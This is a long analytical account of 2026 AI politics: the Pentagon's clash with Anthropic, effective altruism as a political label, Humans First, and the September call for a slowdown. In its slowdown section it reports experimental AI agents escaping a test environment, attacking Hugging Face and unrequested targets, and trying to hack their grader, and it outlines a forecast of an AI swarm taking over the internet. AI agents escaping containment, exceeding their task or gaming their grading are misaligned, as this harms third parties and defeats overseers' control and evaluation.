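Hegseth posted his statement a little over an hour later. He wrote that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and was trying to "strong-arm the United States military into submission", which he called "corporate virtue-signaling that places Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". He added that the terms of service of Anthropic's "defective altruism" would never outweigh the lives of American troops. He claimed that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

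He then ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day, repeated the company's reasons for the two bans and said the company would go to court. It said that Hegseth had no legal power to tell contractors what they could do with Claude outside their military work. It did not address the remarks about effective altruism.

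### What the label added

Nothing in the contract dispute depended on effective altruism. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because of what he judged Claude could do, and he did not rule out such weapons forever. His objection to surveillance covered only Americans. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the statement, *Department of War*, a commenter from outside the United States complained that Anthropic had not refused to help with mass surveillance of foreigners. Effective altruists hold that people count equally wherever they live, so an effective altruist drafting these terms on that principle would very likely have covered foreigners too.

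Still, Hegseth had grounds for linking Anthropic to effective altruism and for thinking that its refusal rested on convictions as well as test results. Amodei and his company had long-standing personal and financial ties to the movement's main funders. Anthropic itself told the court that giving up the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

By using the label, Hegseth attributed those convictions to a specific movement. Software companies routinely restrict what customers may do with their products, and a disagreement about two such restrictions is a matter for lawyers. Hegseth instead described a moral movement trying to take decisions away from elected leaders. His description made it irrelevant whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, which was the question Amodei had raised.

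In a message to employees that leaked in early March, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, and had held to its limits. He later apologized for the tone. In *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, Kahn (2026) judged that Amodei was probably right about the cause of the administration's dislike.

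Accounts differ on the department's deal with OpenAI, announced within hours of the break with Anthropic. National Review, a conservative magazine, wrote that OpenAI's contract contained the same safeguards that had led the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. If so, the safeguards can't have been the real problem, which would support him. But by Kahn's account, OpenAI accepted "any lawful purpose", and the contract merely stated that current laws or policies did not allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

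A limit of that kind lasts only as long as the law or policy behind it, but Anthropic wanted limits that would remain even if either changed. If Kahn is right, the department did not give OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, and the two companies differed on the point in dispute.

Effective altruists on the forum were divided over Hegseth's attack. One said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another thought this was exactly the wrong reaction, arguing that the movement already had a problem with half of the American political spectrum. Some of its tensions with Trump's supporters might be impossible to resolve, this person argued, but the one over AI safety didn't have to be.

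### Two courts on the department's motive

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. The judges in both cases had to consider whether the government was punishing the company for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids.

The California case was decided first. On August 27, 2026, a federal judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures before her, CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and the evidence she cited included the line about effective altruism that Hegseth had used to justify the order.

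The judge had other evidence too, and saw no sign in any of it that officials really thought Anthropic might sabotage its own software. In a memo dated March 2, after the announcements, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities.

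On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way by two votes to one. The California case depended on a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, so it could train a future one to refuse a military task. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" this.

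The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It held that the department acted because of "the company's refusal to assent to a contract term", not because Anthropic favored regulating AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

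The judges disagreed about motive, but they were also looking at different measures. The appeals court considered only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The California judge also considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is an understandable reason for the military to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why the agency that oversees housing finance had to stop using it too. The California judge's explanation, that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, fits those wider measures much better.

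The department can therefore keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases.

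### Humans First

Trump's supporters had little reason to defend Anthropic, whose chief executive had reportedly urged friends to vote for Kamala Harris. The White House could not dismiss the people who wrote to Trump in May as easily.

The letter came from Humans First, a group led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the January 6, 2021 rally beside the White House. More than 60 people signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast. About three dozen signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*.

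They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before release. They argued that the most powerful systems could soon help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, if they couldn't already. They also complained that "unelected elites" were experimenting on the public, referring to the heads of AI companies without naming them.

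Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that most White House officials held the opposite view. They wanted light regulation and fewer state laws, and even those who favored testing models had backed away from requiring government approval. On May 21, a few days after the letter became public, Trump backed off an executive order on AI at the last minute. Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had persuaded him.

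Fortune also reported a new poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, released the poll, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But Trump's advisers had little reason to assume that Republican voters agreed with them.

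### Was it a front?

*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in Jordan Schachtel's newsletter The Dossier, gave the White House's allies a way to explain the letter. It called Humans First "a censorship vehicle, constructed by the Effective Altruist (EA) left". Astroturf is political slang for a fake grassroots movement. Sacks shared another of Schachtel's articles on X and called the group a "censorship power play". By the end of June, Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, though he still sat on several government technology advisory committees.

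Some of the evidence supports Schachtel. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had largely funded. In March 2026 Humans First was still presenting itself as bipartisan. It held a meeting in a New York church hall that brought together Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later it relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes this history.

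Kremer said the bipartisan version failed because the left and the right "operate in completely different ways". That may be true, but Kremer might have given the same explanation if the organizers had worked out that only a conservative group could get a hearing from this White House.

The evidence about money is weaker. The Washington Examiner wrote that "its early funding came from Open Philanthropy", but "its" could refer to either Humans First or the Center for AI Safety. Kremer denied that her group had taken any money from Moskovitz. She said he had not given to the center for several years, and that Humans First had separated from it before she joined. If she is right, people whom effective altruists had funded started the group but do not fund it now.

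People in a front also hide whose interests they are serving, and the signers don't fit that description well. Bannon had been warning his audience for more than a year that AI would destroy jobs. He has called it "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Kremer said she got involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults to take their own lives. Most of the movement's AI money goes toward addressing other dangers.

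The letter itself is closer to the movement's concerns. Biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure are standard worries in AI safety, and approval before release resembles the licensing plan that Jeff Alstott of RAND sent around Congress in 2023. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* noted that one signer, Jason Van Beek, works for the Future of Life Institute. So people in AI safety probably influenced what the letter asked for. But Van Beek signed under his own name, and Bannon and Kremer had their own reasons to want the same thing.

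Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who belongs to Humans First, describes himself as both an effective altruist and a political conservative. His membership confirms that Humans First and effective altruism overlap, but his politics contradict Schachtel's idea that effective altruists are leftists in disguise. Conservatives like Miller are rare among effective altruists, however. Miller wrote that Sacks's attack was a misrepresentation that made him angry, and that effective altruists should "fight back harder" against senior officials who smeared them. He did not have time to write a detailed rebuttal and asked others to write one.

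The label was useful to Sacks because the signers were plainly Trump supporters. He could not call Bannon a radical leftist, as Trump had called Anthropic. By calling the campaign the work of effective altruists, he could treat a disagreement among Republicans as outside interference and avoid explaining why voters who wanted models tested were mistaken. He had made the same argument with his "Doomer Industrial Complex", and now he was using it against his own side. Schachtel compared the group to a product in a new wrapper. That charge is hard to disprove, because anyone who believes it can take each new conservative signer as evidence that the group has become better at disguising itself.

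### Approval without a rule

Within a month of the letter, the administration was deciding case by case which models Americans could use. In June someone found a way around the safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's new general-use model. The workaround might have given users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He refused, and the Commerce Department put export controls on both models, which forced Anthropic to switch Mythos off for everyone for two weeks.

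More than 100 independent security experts signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that the flaw exposed only capabilities that other companies' models already had. The government relaxed the restrictions on Mythos on June 26 and lifted those on Fable four days later, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Also on June 26, OpenAI said it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

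In his account of these events, Kahn quotes an official who told Politico that a company can't tell everyone its product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out. This is a fair reply to Anthropic, and it is also most of the argument for the law that Bannon and Kremer wanted. The difference is that a law would have set a standard in advance for every company, whereas in June officials who had spent months insulting one company got to decide whether it could sell its main products.

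### A conservative case against the philosophy

Some conservatives had a serious objection to the ideas of effective altruism, separate from their concerns about who was funding whom. William Thibeau, who directs a program on the military at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, made this objection in the magazine Compact. He starts from the fact that your daughter's smile is dearer to you than a stranger's. He argues that effective altruists treat this preference as a defect, while he thinks it belongs to a proper moral life, in which people owe most to their families, neighbors and country. In his view, people who care about humanity in general will end up "dissolving America in the name of humanity".

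He is right that there is a conflict. Peter Singer built his argument on the claim that distance makes no moral difference, which is inconsistent with the view that a government should put its own citizens first simply because they are its own. Someone who believes in America First has good reason to dislike the philosophy, regardless of what effective altruists think about AI.

But Thibeau makes the movement sound more demanding than it usually is. Members who keep the 10% pledge still have 90% of their income for their daughters and everyone else. He also brings in the Zizians, a violent splinter group from the San Francisco Bay Area rationalist scene that he says people have linked to six killings. Like Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, the group has little to do with donating malaria nets.

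Thibeau's proposals are more practical than his philosophy. He wants Congress to make the networks that fund AI labs disclose their grants, and he wants companies that sell models to the government to reveal the instructions and values they train into those models. People who worry about AI safety could support both. He also wants suppliers to certify that their systems will carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto", which was the department's position in the Anthropic dispute. If Amodei was right about reliability, that demand has a practical problem, because a system could carry out a lawful order badly.

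### The money still to come

Over the summer, conservative critics shifted their attention from what effective altruists had already spent to what they were about to receive. Thibeau wrote that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, but he named neither the grantmakers nor his source. The total is believable, given that Coefficient Giving planned to spend $1 billion in 2026 on GiveWell's health programs alone. But if it covers everything those grantmakers fund, a large part probably paid for things like malaria medicine, which makes the total a poor measure of their spending on AI.

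An earlier figure from the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, has the same problem. The group counted $5.9 billion over six years. The Washington Examiner introduced this as money for shaping the AI debate, but the total also includes left-of-center political causes and nonprofit grantmaking in general. It is about twelve times Nirit Weiss-Blatt's half a billion for work on existential risk from AI, mostly because the two totals cover different things.

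Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to go public within about a year. Thibeau reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth and that the company matches employees' donations. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication often hostile to effective altruism, estimated that the resulting money for philanthropy would total well over $100 billion across the two companies.

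A rough calculation makes this plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June, so a person with a hypothetical 1% stake who gave away 80% of it would donate about $7.7 billion. If donors pledged a tenth of the company's shares, those shares would be worth nearly $100 billion, without any contribution from OpenAI. Spending 5% of that each year, roughly the minimum that American law requires of private foundations, would amount to about $5 billion, four times Thibeau's figure for 2025.

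The estimate depends on share prices that could fall and on pledges that people could interpret loosely. It also doesn't show which causes would get the money. Pirate Wires expected much of it to pass through a small group of organizations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Coefficient Giving's decision in July to spend more on health suggests that a large part of the new wealth could go to health, the movement's oldest cause.

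Even so, a handful of organizations advising people who became rich from AI would have a great deal of influence over AI research and policy. Critics objected in 2023 that one funder was deciding which problems got Washington's attention. That objection becomes stronger as the sums grow, and it applies whether or not the advisers are right about the danger.

In May, the New York Post extended the argument to the press with a report on journalists who have ties to effective altruism. Some journalists do have such ties, most clearly through the Tarbell Center's fellowships. Readers should know who pays a reporter's salary, and a tie like this is a reason to check the reporter's work, but it doesn't by itself show that a story is wrong.

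### The industry's money

Critics of effective altruism seldom compared these sums with the AI industry's political spending. By the end of June, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, had become the largest donor to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Brockman had also contributed to Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC.

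Dollar for dollar, this money bears more directly on AI policy than the movement's grants do. A billion dollars in grants may pay for mosquito nets, animal welfare work and research on neural networks. Leading the Future exists to influence elections, and its donors have an obvious interest in the rules the winners will write. Brockman's gifts don't prove that he got anything in return, just as Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic didn't prove that his grants were affected by it.

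Kremer, a conservative, told the Washington Examiner that she had been horrified to learn how much AI companies were putting into lobbying groups. She said many people who had taken the companies' money wouldn't dare speak out.

### The employees' statement

In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow down their companies. Pirate Wires treated the signers and the future donors as largely the same people, who were afraid of what they had built and about to get rich from it.

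The statement is difficult to explain as regulatory capture. A company might want rules that burden its rivals, but these employees were asking the government to hold back the firms whose shares they expected to sell. A slowdown could easily have lowered the share price. If the government had slowed every company equally, it might also have protected the two leading firms from competitors, so the employees' interests were mixed. Still, people who mainly wanted to get rich would not normally ask for a slowdown a few months before a share sale.

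The signers are also hard to describe as one company's ideologues. Both firms employ many effective altruists, and some of them presumably signed. But OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and its president was Trump's biggest super PAC donor. Some OpenAI employees were now asking Trump for the same thing as employees of the company he had called "Leftwing nut jobs".

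## The call for a slowdown and the administration's answer, September 8 to 15, 2026

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the employees who had signed July's statement. The employees had asked Washington to back an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They had not asked for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called outright for slower development. Two days later President Trump answered that the danger was a hoax, and the Department of War blamed effective altruism.

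### The Hugging Face attack and a resignation

Much of the alarm went back to July, when experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's closed test environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. The models were agents, which can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. Amodei later said that they attacked targets unrelated to their task that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Other companies, including Anthropic, had milder incidents of the same kind.

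In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that people inside the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". The resignation was in the news by Wednesday, September 9, and by Friday the warning had passed 150 million views, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reported that Coxon was 27 and British, and had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. That experience makes Coxon a good witness to what insiders believed, but their prediction could still be wrong.

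OpenAI published its own safety proposals in the days before Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements, including common tests, independent assessments and rules for reporting incidents. He also wanted shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI would support international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed.

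The administration's first replies came on Thursday, September 10, and were milder than those of the following week. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as he left Dallas, where he had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the sidelines of a Republican convention. In Washington, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, told a defense industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop". He said that Coxon's "well-written tweet" had brought together people's fears of data centers, unemployment and change in general. His remedies were the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with the government, two of which were also in the plan that Amodei published two days later.

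### What Amodei proposed

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down the improvement of their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than the one behind that attack, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast had a firmer basis than most earlier warnings about AI because it started from an attack that had already happened.

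Amodei also wrote that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute organized its open letter for a six-month pause, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, so researchers could now learn a great deal from "an extra year or two".

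His plan had three steps:

1. **Resident evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including offices, badges and laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
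2. **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** They would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competitors who jointly agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law, so this step needs the government's help.
3. **Talks with authoritarian governments, including China's.** Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

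The evaluators come first because no company will slow down on a rival's word alone. Banks already have government supervisors working among their staff. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the third step, a speed limit, to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A speed limit would be harder to verify, which weakens the comparison. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, and probably where a large data center is, but not whether the computers inside are training a better AI or serving customers. Amodei acknowledged that verification would be difficult.

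He was not asking for a halt. Companies would keep training models, and he expected progress to go on feeling fast.

### Who agreed and who did not

Altman agreed the same day. He called the evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would have them too, and wrote that the benefits of slower progress would far outweigh the drawbacks. Elon Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but called the direction "correct for meeting this critical moment". Earlier in the year, Hassabis had proposed a standards body for advanced AI, modeled on the one that the American securities industry funds to police itself. By Saturday afternoon, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) was reporting the story as a joint call.

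Two of the industry's most powerful executives opposed the call for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that every lab could set its own pace and already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, since it would be liable for any harm. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Huang had a lot to lose from a slowdown, because companies that build AI more slowly need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

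Zuckerberg's argument works for harm that a court could make one company pay for. It works less well for a swarm that takes down the internet, since the damage could exceed what any company is worth. It also doesn't address Amodei's argument that companies should act together because one that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't.

Microsoft's leaders took a middle position. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of resident evaluators, but did not want "a handful of entities" in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing AI safely, but thought Anthropic was adding to the danger by treating Claude too much like a person.

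Others thought Amodei was asking for far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h, when the only sensible thing was to stop the car.

### "I am the Hoax Buster"

On Sunday, September 13, reporters asked Trump about the slowdown while he was watching golf at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, also quotes him saying "We can put guardrails", before he complained that "negative forces" were bringing up things that he said wouldn't happen.

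He dropped the concession the next day. In six posts on Truth Social on Monday, September 14, he repeatedly called the danger a hoax. "I am the Hoax Buster, and I'm right now breaking another Hoax," he wrote, then described robots marching into American cities. He said this hoax was wilder than the Russia investigation and the "Global Warming Scam". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

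In another post, Trump wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. As evidence, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

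These claims don't fit together very well. If Anthropic was about to do something bad enough for the president to stop it, at least some of the danger is real. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, before the end of the decade that Coxon was worried about, and his successor may be neither strong nor smart. Amodei's forecast may turn out to be wrong, but it is a "hoax" only if he doesn't believe it, and Trump offered no evidence of that.

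The same afternoon, Huang was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, a conference run by the technology podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. Trump phoned, and Huang put him on speaker. Trump told an audience of thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

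### When officials first named effective altruism

In the widely quoted parts of his posts, Trump blamed Democrats, Amodei and unnamed traitors, but not effective altruists. The Department of War named them in an X post with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism" and "The United States will continue to be AI DOMINANT!" It is the earliest official attack on the movement by name in that week's coverage. The post's ID number, which encodes when it went up, gives a time of 12:31 p.m. Eastern on Monday, September 14.

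It came from the account of the department's chief technology officer, Michael. At 5:34 p.m. the same account posted a clip of the Fox News interview in which Michael traced effective altruism and the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini describes "a chorus of Trump officials" condemning the movement and quotes Pete Hegseth among them, but Hegseth made those remarks in February. On September 14 the official attacks that named the movement came mainly from Michael and his office. More attacks followed, including the images that Gold (2026) described three days later in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

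Michael had changed his explanation over the weekend. In Thursday's speech, as Claims Journal reported it, he attributed the alarm to fear of change and didn't mention effective altruism. Fear of change could explain why a tweet frightened the public, but not easily why the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who were making the changes, wanted to go slower. He probably turned to an ideology after they spoke partly because it could explain their position.

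Sacks had offered a different explanation the week before. As Coxon's warning spread, he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", military slang for a psychological operation. They connected it to the midterm elections and to competition from open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Companies that charge for their models do have a motive, since free ones threaten their business. But Coxon's posts attacked OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most to gain from such an operation. The July attack on Hugging Face also gave people enough reason to be frightened in September without anyone coordinating them. Amodei and Altman did coordinate, but they did so publicly and asked the government for help.

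The most developed attack on the movement that Monday came from outside the government. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that works closely with the Pentagon, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* in The Free Press. Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims to know where history is going and expects everyone else to obey.

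Part of this is a fair complaint about an elite, and critics on the left had made it in 2023. But it applies to accelerating AI as much as to slowing it, because a few companies were deciding how quickly to build the technology and nobody had voted on that either. Whatever his motives, Amodei used his essay to ask governments to regulate companies like his, and he argued that more time would let society have a say.

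### The administration's case against slowing down

Trump's best argument was about China, although he made it carelessly. He said Chinese President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that his government would not hold AI back, but Trump gave no source, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. A better version of the argument wouldn't rely on this announcement.

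Suppose that China's best models are six months behind America's and that companies in both countries are advancing at the same speed. If American companies alone halve their speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and China catches up after a year. If they slow by a tenth, the lead lasts five years, so a small slowdown is feasible. But Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous. A country with a six-month lead can't delay that long, because its rival would reach the dangerous level first. China would have to slow down as well, and Amodei ranked that agreement as the hardest to get.

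Some evidence suggested that China saw AI as a contest. On September 13 its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in an article that AI was "the main battleground" of global technological competition, and he singled out American models for their hacking abilities. He also warned that AI endangered China's own security, mostly because foreign powers might use it. If Beijing feared American AI, it had a reason to bargain over it, and Xi was due at the White House the following week.

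Trump and Amodei disagree about what winning means. "Whoever wins with AI wins" is true if the country that builds the most powerful AI stays in control of it. Amodei worries that it might not, in which case building it first would not be a win. Trump asserted, without giving a reason, that the country would stay in control. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely should side with Trump on the race, but anyone who thinks it fairly likely should want an agreement with China, even if that narrows the American lead.

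The economic argument is simpler. Trump called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". Shares slipped on Monday morning because investors expected a slower buildout to reduce demand for chips and construction materials. Forlini reports that the administration feared any slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Those losses would soon reach people with retirement savings and people who build data centers, while the benefits of caution are uncertain.

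A slowdown could also delay medical cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes in his essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay will mean a great many preventable deaths. He accepts the delay because he thinks the alternative risks something worse. But anyone who expects the cures and doubts the danger should strongly oppose a slowdown.

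None of this measures how dangerous AI is. A fall in share prices reflects what investors expect to earn, and an attack that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would hurt the same investors.

The administration also distrusted companies that asked for rules. Trump wondered when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Amodei couldn't be asking for rules that would ruin his company in order to make money, so the suspicion makes more sense if the rules wouldn't ruin it. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and its rivals complained that the limits on advertising would protect Marlboro's lead.

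Anthropic was in a similar position. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry rather than an ally of Trump, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. OpenAI, the other main supporter of the plan, had less to gain from preserving the current ranking, and said it would put off its own share sale past 2026 while it worked on safety.

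A company's willingness to slow down alone is a good test of its sincerity. In September Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In November Amodei added that the company would not use each new leading model for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how little this was. Even if each wait delayed everything by the full 14 days, the total delay over six generations of models would be 84 days, far short of a year or two. Someone who suspected that Amodei wanted restraint mainly from other people could point to that number, though a company that stops alone also gives up its place to rivals who may be less careful.

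Still, distrust of AI companies is an odd reason to leave them unregulated. Karpf shared much of Trump's suspicion of Amodei and concluded that someone outside the industry should set its pace.

### Altman, Musk and the charge against the movement

The case for blaming effective altruists for the slowdown call is strongest with Amodei, who has old ties to the movement's funders. But Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has ever identified as an effective altruist. Amodei also says he rejected a pause in 2023, when people close to the movement were already campaigning for one, and changed his mind after the events of this summer.

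Altman fits much worse. OpenAI took $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, but two directors with ties to the movement voted to fire him in November 2023, and they were no longer on the board when he returned. He has no obvious reason to do what the movement wants. Musk was never really part of the movement, and he worked for Trump in early 2025.

A more careful critic could say that effective altruists shaped the ideas without giving the orders, and would be partly right. Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR began inside a research center founded by Paul Christiano, the former adviser to Open Philanthropy. If Amodei's plan went ahead, some of the evaluators would come from circles that effective altruists helped to build, which is a reason to ask who chooses and pays them. But these ties don't explain why three competitors,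 two of whom had spent years fighting each other in public and in court, agreed that weekend that they were all going too fast.

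## The campaign and the White House memo, September 16 to 24, 2026

On Wednesday, September 16, an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with his fist raised in front of the Pentagon. The caption read "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper (Mathur, 2026). Emil Michael's office had posted its line about Americanism two days earlier. By the following week, a memo attacking effective altruism was going around the White House.

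The caption closely resembles a line from Trump's 2019 State of the Union address, in which he resolved that America would "never be a socialist country". Socialists want to change how a country is run, so a politician can sensibly promise to stop them, but effective altruism isn't a system of government, and nobody had proposed adopting it as one. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had asked for outside evaluators and slower development, which the caption didn't mention.

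### The images

On September 17 Semafor's Gold described a pro-AI meme campaign in which the administration cast effective altruists "as the enemy". The post that illustrated the story came from the account of Michael's office, so he is responsible for it even if someone else drew the picture.

The office used the same style for subjects unrelated to effective altruism. In June, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon shamed after promoting QAnon imagery in Trump post* (2026), it shared three memes that appeared to celebrate Trump's plan to invest in quantum computing. They borrowed from QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump is secretly at war with a "Deep State". Its followers expect a "Great Awakening", when the public will learn of this war. On October 8 the account posted Trump seated under a giant glowing letter Q, with the caption "The Great Quantum Awakening". Jared Holt, who studies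 online extremism, called it "QAnon slop on a verified government account". Since the office promoted quantum computing this way, it would probably have promoted fast AI development in much the same way, whoever the opponent was.

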